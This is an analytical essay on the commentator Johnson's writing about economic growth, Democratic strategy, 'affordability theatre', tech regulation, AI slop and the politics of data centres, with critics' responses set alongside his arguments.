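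Johnson conceded that the entry-level job market looked "a little grim" and that inflation was too high. Later in the same conversation, he said that Trump had won largely because of the cost of living and was making the "cost of living crisis" worse. If there is such a crisis, people who tell pollsters that the economy is bad are not just repeating what they saw online. Mounk offered an explanation that depends less on the media. He argued that American living standards doubled between 1935 and 1960 and again by 1985, and that people still treat that exceptional period as normal. Johnson partly agreed, citing the economist Robert Gordon's argument that plumbing, electricity and antibiotics changed daily life more than computers have.

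### The case for growth

In October 2024, Johnson wrote *Economic Growth Is Good, Actually*, about whether growth makes people's lives better, for The Bulwark, an anti-Trump site. He was responding to a viral thread calling for communal kitchens and hand-washed laundry, which had set off an argument about "degrowth", the idea that rich countries should deliberately produce and consume less. Johnson dismissed degrowth in a sentence and argued against a conservative critic, Tanner Greer, who had written that neoliberals measure everything in dollars and "cannot tell you why you are unhappy".

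Johnson replied that economists and officials discuss loneliness, low birth rates and deaths of despair all the time. He said they watch gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, because it rises and falls with most other things people want, including life satisfaction, safety, leisure and infant survival. He acknowledged that birth rates are an exception, as they tend to be lower in richer countries. He also cited migration, saying that people leave poor, traditional societies for rich ones and hardly anyone goes the other way. He said the New Right praises community and courage but has no plan for producing either.

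That last point is a fair challenge to the New Right, but it does not answer Greer, because showing that one side lacks a plan does not show that the other has one. The correlations also have limits. Good government may make a country both rich and content, and comparing poor countries with rich ones is a poor guide to what another decade of growth would do for a country that is already rich. In *A response to the Financial Times*, Timothée Parrique (2026) argues that a columnist making a similar case for growth overstated the studies' findings on wellbeing and poverty.

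The Sling's *The Hollowness of Growth as an Objective* raises a different objection, from the left, without naming Johnson. Its author rejects degrowth but asks who gets the money. If an economy created $100 billion a year and gave 90% of it to the richest 1%, everyone else would share $10 billion. If it created only $50 billion but divided it evenly, they would share $49.5 billion. Johnson agrees that GDP is an imperfect measure and supports a safety net, so the dispute is over how often growth and fairness conflict. He says little about that in his essay, which is aimed mostly at conservatives.

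### Policy before messaging

By March 2025 Johnson was a contributing writer at The Dispatch, a centre-right magazine. In *Democrats Need to Dig Deep* (2025) he argued that the Democrats had misdiagnosed their defeat in November 2024. The party's leaders wanted better slogans and more podcasts, but Johnson thought voters had understood the Democrats well enough and disliked what they stood for, especially on the border, policing and culture. In his view, a party cannot win enough votes to gain power while holding views far from the public's, so where opinion runs 80 to 20 against the Democrats, they should moderate first and persuade later.

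He applied this to immigration, his own favourite cause. After years of arguing for more of it, he wrote that Democrats could not "lecture the problem away" and should be visibly tougher on illegal immigration while defending legal routes. He wanted them to protect gay and transgender people from discrimination at work and in housing, but to stop fighting over transgender athletes in women's sport. He also thought they should govern their own cities better and promise to repeal Trump's tariffs on their first day in power.

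Kamala Harris is an awkward case for the argument because Johnson credits her with moving to the centre in 2024, yet she lost. He attributes the loss to the reputation that left-wing activists had given the party, her own positions in the 2020 primary and her refusal to break with Joe Biden. These reasons are plausible, but they suggest that a change of policy achieves little until voters believe it, and convincing them depends partly on messaging.

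Some critics doubt the premise. Outside the Beltway's *Ezra Klein is Looking for Change in the Wrong Places* disputes Klein's assumption that people vote based on policy and gives more weight to the structure of American elections. Dustin Guastella (2026), in *Why the "Affordability Agenda" Won't Deliver for Democrats*, says that a lasting majority requires populism. Johnson had answered Guastella's argument in advance, saying that Democrats who talk only about economics are hoping to avoid the subjects on which voters disagree with them.

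He also predicted that the party could win the 2026 midterms without changing much, because voters tend to turn against whoever holds power. Democrats won the House that November. The result fits his forecast but cannot test his main claim, which is about large, lasting majorities.

### Affordability theatre

"Affordability" had by then become a favourite word in both parties. In *Affordability Theater Is a Band-Aid, Not a Cure*, a Dispatch column of April 2026, Johnson defined affordability theatre as promising to make life more affordable without making anything cheaper. He said both parties practise it but Trump had made it a way of governing, first raising prices through his own policies and then offering a subsidy, a tax gimmick or a cheque to cover the damage.

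Johnson's main example is the proposal to send Americans rebate cheques to offset the cost of tariffs. Patricia Lopez (2025), in *Those $2,000 Tariff Checks Are a Shell Game*, cites an estimate by the Budget Lab at Yale that tariffs had cost the average family $1,800. A family that received a single $2,000 cheque would therefore seem to be $200 ahead, but the higher prices would remain after it had spent the money. Lopez's column, as HeraldNet printed it, put the cost of the cheques at $450 billion even if they went only to people earning under $100,000. That was more than twice what the tariffs had raised, so taxpayers would eventually have to cover the difference.

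Johnson would rather address the cause of the price increase, by repealing tariffs, as he had urged Democrats to do a year earlier, and by building more homes, which CNL campaigns for. Brookings' *Thinking about the growing housing affordability problem* explains why help for buyers alone, such as cheaper mortgages or access to retirement savings for a deposit, can make matters worse when builders cannot build more. Suppose ten families are bidding for nine homes and the government gives each family $20,000. One family still goes without, and the bidding raises prices by close to $20,000.

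Matthew Yglesias gives an example from both parties in Slow Boring's *Trump embraces affordability slop*. Biden in January 2022 and Trump four years later each announced a crackdown on the concentrated meatpacking industry, hoping to lower prices or at least appear decisive. In *What does it mean to be "laser-focused on affordability"?*, written after the midterms, Yglesias (2026) complained that Democrats had agreed on a slogan rather than a plan.

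Johnson's definition is open to challenge because it covers only prices. The Patriot Post's *How to Think About Affordability* (2026) points out that affordability also depends on what people can pay. By that measure, a housing voucher makes a home more affordable for a poor family even if rents don't change. The safety net that Johnson supports consists largely of such payments. His criticism is strongest where the government caused the price rise and could reverse it. He does not object to all cheques. He told Mounk that the pandemic stimulus payments had been "very, very popular" and cited them as evidence that voters notice when a government delivers.

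## Technology and AI in his commentary, 2023 to 2026

Johnson wrote about technology policy before he had a newsletter, but he took up AI gradually. It was a passing example in a 2023 essay on European regulation, a regular item in Infinite Scroll by 2025, and the subject of two podcast episodes in the spring of 2026.

### Two arguments against regulating technology companies

On 20 March 2023 the USA Today Network published Johnson's op-ed *Joe Biden should stay above the populist anti-tech fray. This is why* (2023). In his State of the Union address, Biden had called on Congress to pass the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. The bill would stop large technology firms from favouring their own products on their own platforms (Fortune, 2022). Amazon, for instance, runs a marketplace and also sells in it, so it can list its own batteries above a rival's.

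Johnson called the bill "deceptively named" and the last thing America needed. He wrote that conservatives and progressives gave different reasons for taking "the populist hammer" to the biggest companies, but that many of those reasons came from "political vendettas". He asked whether the country should risk its national and economic security to settle a grudge. His opening argument did not involve AI, although ChatGPT had been public for almost four months.

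A bill is not bad just because its supporters have bad motives. Amazon has a conflict of interest regardless of how its critics feel about the company, and PPI, which then housed CNL, had taken money from three of the bill's main targets. A better argument against the bill is that its ban would cover practices customers like, such as Google showing its own maps in search results. The Washington Examiner made a similar argument in *When rare bipartisanship threatens US tech leadership* (2026), after Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced a revised version of the bill. The newspaper compared the bill to the European Union's Digital Markets Act, one of the laws Johnson had attacked in his second op-ed.

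Foreign Policy published that piece, *Europe's Tech Curbs Are a Double-Edged Sword*, in October 2023. Johnson argued that Europe could not lead in technology and had settled for leading in regulating it. He counted 36 American companies and three European ones among the world's 50 largest technology companies. Apple alone was worth $2.7 trillion, nearly as much as Europe's entire technology industry. He thought European laws were both strict and badly written, and that they mostly affected foreign companies. The EU had singled out 22 services for close oversight under the Digital Markets Act, of which 21 were American and the other was TikTok. He called the resulting fines "rent extraction", meaning that Europe was taking a share of other people's success without adding to it. He acknowledged that light regulation in the United States had produced disasters too, including illegal collusion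 to hold down wages and Facebook's role in the genocide in Myanmar.

Johnson discussed AI twice in the essay. He noted that Britain was about to host an AI safety summit and that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted to lead the world in governing AI. Johnson gave Britain "little to no chance" of leading in AI development, since Google's DeepMind was the only major AI firm there. He also reported that business leaders warned the EU's planned AI Act could drive away investment and talent, and that experts warned it might not even define AI properly. In both passages, Johnson presented AI as another technology that Europe would rather regulate than build. He did not discuss whether the dangers the summit was meant to address were real.

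Johnson has strong evidence that Europe is far behind, but weaker evidence that regulation is to blame. He names founders of Stripe, WhatsApp and Google as Europeans who moved to America before starting their companies. But Google's Sergey Brin, who left Moscow as a small child, and WhatsApp's Jan Koum, who was born in Ukraine, came from countries outside the EU. All three companies are also older than the General Data Protection Regulation, the 2018 privacy law that Johnson criticises most. Europe was already behind before it had these rules. Johnson half concedes this when he describes a "chicken-and-egg dynamic" in which Europe regulates harshly partly because it has so few large tech companies of its own to protect. This leaves him with the narrower, more plausible claim that the rules will keep Europe behind.

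Zach Meyers (2023), in *Ignore the nay-sayers*, expected Brussels to keep setting the rules for technology worldwide. Europeans worry that foreign competitors with lower standards will undercut them, and the EU's answer is the "Brussels effect". A global company often follows EU rules everywhere because running one version of a product is cheaper than running two, so its European rivals are at no disadvantage. This answers the worry well for established European firms, but less well for start-ups that cannot afford the lawyers, and Johnson says Europe lacks start-ups.

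Neither writer's test suits an AI safety summit very well, because a country that builds no AI will still use it and has reason to want a say in how safe it is.

### Slop, feeds and "our grim AI future"

After 2023, Johnson turned to protest, growth and the Democrats' troubles in his magazine columns. PPI lists eight of his op-eds up to April 2026, none with AI in the title. He wrote about AI in his newsletter instead, as one of the things happening to the internet.

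On 21 May 2025 he published "Stop Calling Everything Slop", subtitled "The degradation of a once-useful term". "Slop" is a word for worthless material that people produce in bulk with AI, such as fake photographs or videos with a synthetic narrator. Johnson complained that people had stretched the word too far. Scientific American later ran a similar defence of careful usage. The article argued that slop now costs almost nothing to make with AI, but takes up everyone else's attention and makes them doubt what they are seeing. Having a word for such material helps people to discourage it, but only if they don't also use it for original work that a person has made with AI's help. Johnson's own podcast stretched the word in March 2026, when it discussed whether Democrats had a "slopulism" problem, meaning popular but unaffordable tax cuts.

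Other posts from that summer were gloomier. In a newsletter of 14 June 2025, which appears on his Bluesky feed, Johnson wrote about the fight over abundance and promised to go "deeper into our grim AI future". Two weeks later the Weekly Scroll covered "serious developments in AI copyright law", probably that week's rulings by two federal judges in California on whether companies may train AI on copyrighted books. He also discussed YouTube's slop problems in that issue and returned to them in July.

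He gave more space to the algorithms that choose what people see. In "The Carcinization of Content", from July 2025, he compared social media sites to the crustaceans that have separately evolved crab-like forms, because he thought every site was turning into TikTok, an endless run of short vertical videos. In August he wrote that Facebook had started out talking about human connection, but its owner, Meta, now tried to maximise the time people spend watching clips alone. A month later, after reading Chris Hayes's book *The Sirens' Call*, he was thinking about "how much of our lives we unconsciously surrender to algorithms".

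A feed of this kind promotes whatever holds people's attention, regardless of who made it or why. When each video took a day to film, a person could try only so many. With AI, one person can post hundreds and let the algorithm find the few that work. Such easy production would do much less harm on a site where people saw only what their friends had chosen to share, so Johnson's complaint about feeds may matter more for the future of slop than his complaint about the word.

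He does not conclude that people should avoid screens. In an October 2025 guide to introducing children to technology, he advised parents to give them a tablet as early as age three or four. The following January he interviewed Representative Jake Auchincloss about a bill that would require age checks through a phone's operating system rather than through each app. In principle, a family would then prove a child's age once instead of giving documents to every company that asked.

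Around late May 2026, he sent paying subscribers "Weekly Scroll: AI THREAT LEVELS". Reletter lists the subtitle as "AI - COMING FOR YOUR CELEBRITIES? YOUR JOBS? YOUR MIND?" The capitals look like a joke about alarmist headlines, and the questions don't commit him to any answers. They do show that his interest had spread from AI's effects on the internet to its possible effects on jobs and people's thinking.

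### The fight over data centres

By then AI had become a political problem, largely because AI companies were building data centres, which are warehouses full of computers, all over the country. About 70% of Americans told Gallup that they would oppose one in their area. According to The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*, New York had passed a moratorium on new data centres by August 2026 and fourteen other states had considered restrictions. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill for a national moratorium, to allow time for research and public input.

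Johnson took up the subject on 8 May 2026, when the New Liberal Podcast released *How Worried Are you About Data Centers?*, an interview with the writer Andy Masley. According to the episode's description, popular discourse is full of "scary stories" in which data centres steal land, drink up water and make people sick. The episode is meant to separate what is real from "fake news" and explain "why people fall for misinformation". Johnson probably wrote the description, since CNL's website credits him as the author of its podcast posts. The wording suggests that he thought much of the alarm was unfounded, though the description also lists what Masley does worry about among the topics to be covered.

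Masley, who taught high-school physics for seven years, is among the best-known critics of the panic. In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast with Jon Bateman, he argues that data centres are not especially resource-intensive. Metacast's *Andy Masley on the data center backlash* (2026) adds that data centres do cause noise and air pollution, and that large construction projects occasionally disrupt nearby water supplies.

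Those qualifications matter a great deal to people who live near a data centre. Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and many data centres remove that heat by evaporating water. A data centre that used a million gallons a day would take a trivial share of the United States' water, but a fifth of the supply in a town with five million gallons a day. The effect on electricity bills also varies locally, so a national average doesn't show what will happen in a particular town. If a utility has to build new lines and power stations for a data centre and spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay more. If the data centre covers those costs and contributes to the cost of the existing grid, households may pay less.

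Some opponents reject the terms of the comparison. The Intercept (2026) interviewed a critic named Walsh about investor Kevin O'Leary's claim that building data centres is a national security priority in the race with China. Walsh replied that people are not safe without clean air and water. Johnson's 2023 op-ed also defended technology companies on national security grounds, so it is open to the same reply.

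The best objection to the episode's approach, however, is that most people may be angry about something other than water. The New Yorker's programme also mentions jobs and privacy. The Contrarian, a liberal news site, links the protests in Michigan, Georgia, Pennsylvania and New Jersey to a wider resentment of technology companies for hiding the harm their products do and for offering users less while taking more from them. A town council can't vote on these complaints, but it can refuse a building permit. Someone who opposes a data centre for these reasons will not change their mind on learning that it uses less water than a golf course.

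Masley's side can reasonably answer that if the worry is unemployment or the power of a few companies, blocking a building in one county does little about either, because the company can build in the next. Laws on employment, privacy or competition would address those worries directly, and voters who have the facts wrong are less likely to ask for them. Sanders's national moratorium would stop companies from moving to another county, but not to another country.

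### What should Democrats do about it?

Johnson has offered the parties little advice on AI. His 2025 advice to moderate first and persuade later would put Democrats on the public's side here, since the 70% majority against local data centres is close to the 80 to 20 splits he had in mind. Yet the podcast episode treats the fears as a matter of misinformation and aims to persuade. The two are compatible if a podcaster's job differs from a candidate's, or if people who object to a data centre nearby would accept one elsewhere. YIMBYs have spent years arguing against that kind of local objection to housing. The analogy is imperfect, because new homes mostly serve people who will live in the area, while a data centre's customers may be anywhere.

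Other writers have been more definite. The Contrarian declares that "the anti-Big Tech mandate is here" and urges Democrats to use it, though many of them remain tied to the interests behind the building boom. Yglesias doubted in February 2026 that the AI backlash was real. The state restrictions that followed make his doubt hard to maintain about data centres, whatever people feel about AI in general. Although Derek Thompson is a leading advocate of abundance, he accepted in *Why Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026) that the hostility was real and influential. To explain it, he invited Jasmine Sun, a writer who had travelled through the Midwest to investigate. Johnson's episode starts from a similar premise but focuses more on whether the complaints are true.

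The writer Dan Kagan-Kans has made a different charge, that the left ignores AI. Johnson is on the centre-left, but his podcast gives the charge some support. Play Podcasts lists about fifty episodes between February 2025 and May 2026, and only the latest two mention AI in their titles or descriptions. Tariffs, immigration and housing all came up well before then.

### Is advanced AI dangerous?

Johnson has said very little in public about whether AI could become dangerous enough to restrain. In 2023 he treated the British safety summit as a question of industrial prestige. The three fears in his 2026 subtitle do not include AI escaping human control. His podcast considered the long-term future of humanity in an April 2026 episode with the economist Dean Spears, but the subject was falling population. His background in effective altruism does not show his view either, because many people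 in that movement regard AI as a grave risk while others care mainly about global poverty, the cause that Johnson's own charity drives served.

The closest he has come is *Abundance and AI FT. Alex Bores*, which the podcast released on 30 April 2026. Bores, a New York state legislator, was running for Congress in Manhattan and had made AI regulation a large part of his campaign. According to the episode's description, this drew "a series of attacks from tech billionaires". In *The Politics and Politicking of AI with Assemblymember Alex Bores* (2026), Frazier, Bores and Rozenshtein discuss the millions of dollars spent on the race. Interest groups worked both for and against Bores, so his loss in the Democratic primary is weak evidence of what voters think about regulating AI.

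The description has a very different tone from the 2023 op-ed, which portrayed the people attacking technology companies as populists with a grudge. In the description, the attackers are the companies' owners, and the guest is the regulator. Johnson had not necessarily changed his mind. The 2023 bill was about how companies compete, and a person can oppose it while wanting rules on what AI systems may do. Johnson also interviews many politicians without endorsing their bills.
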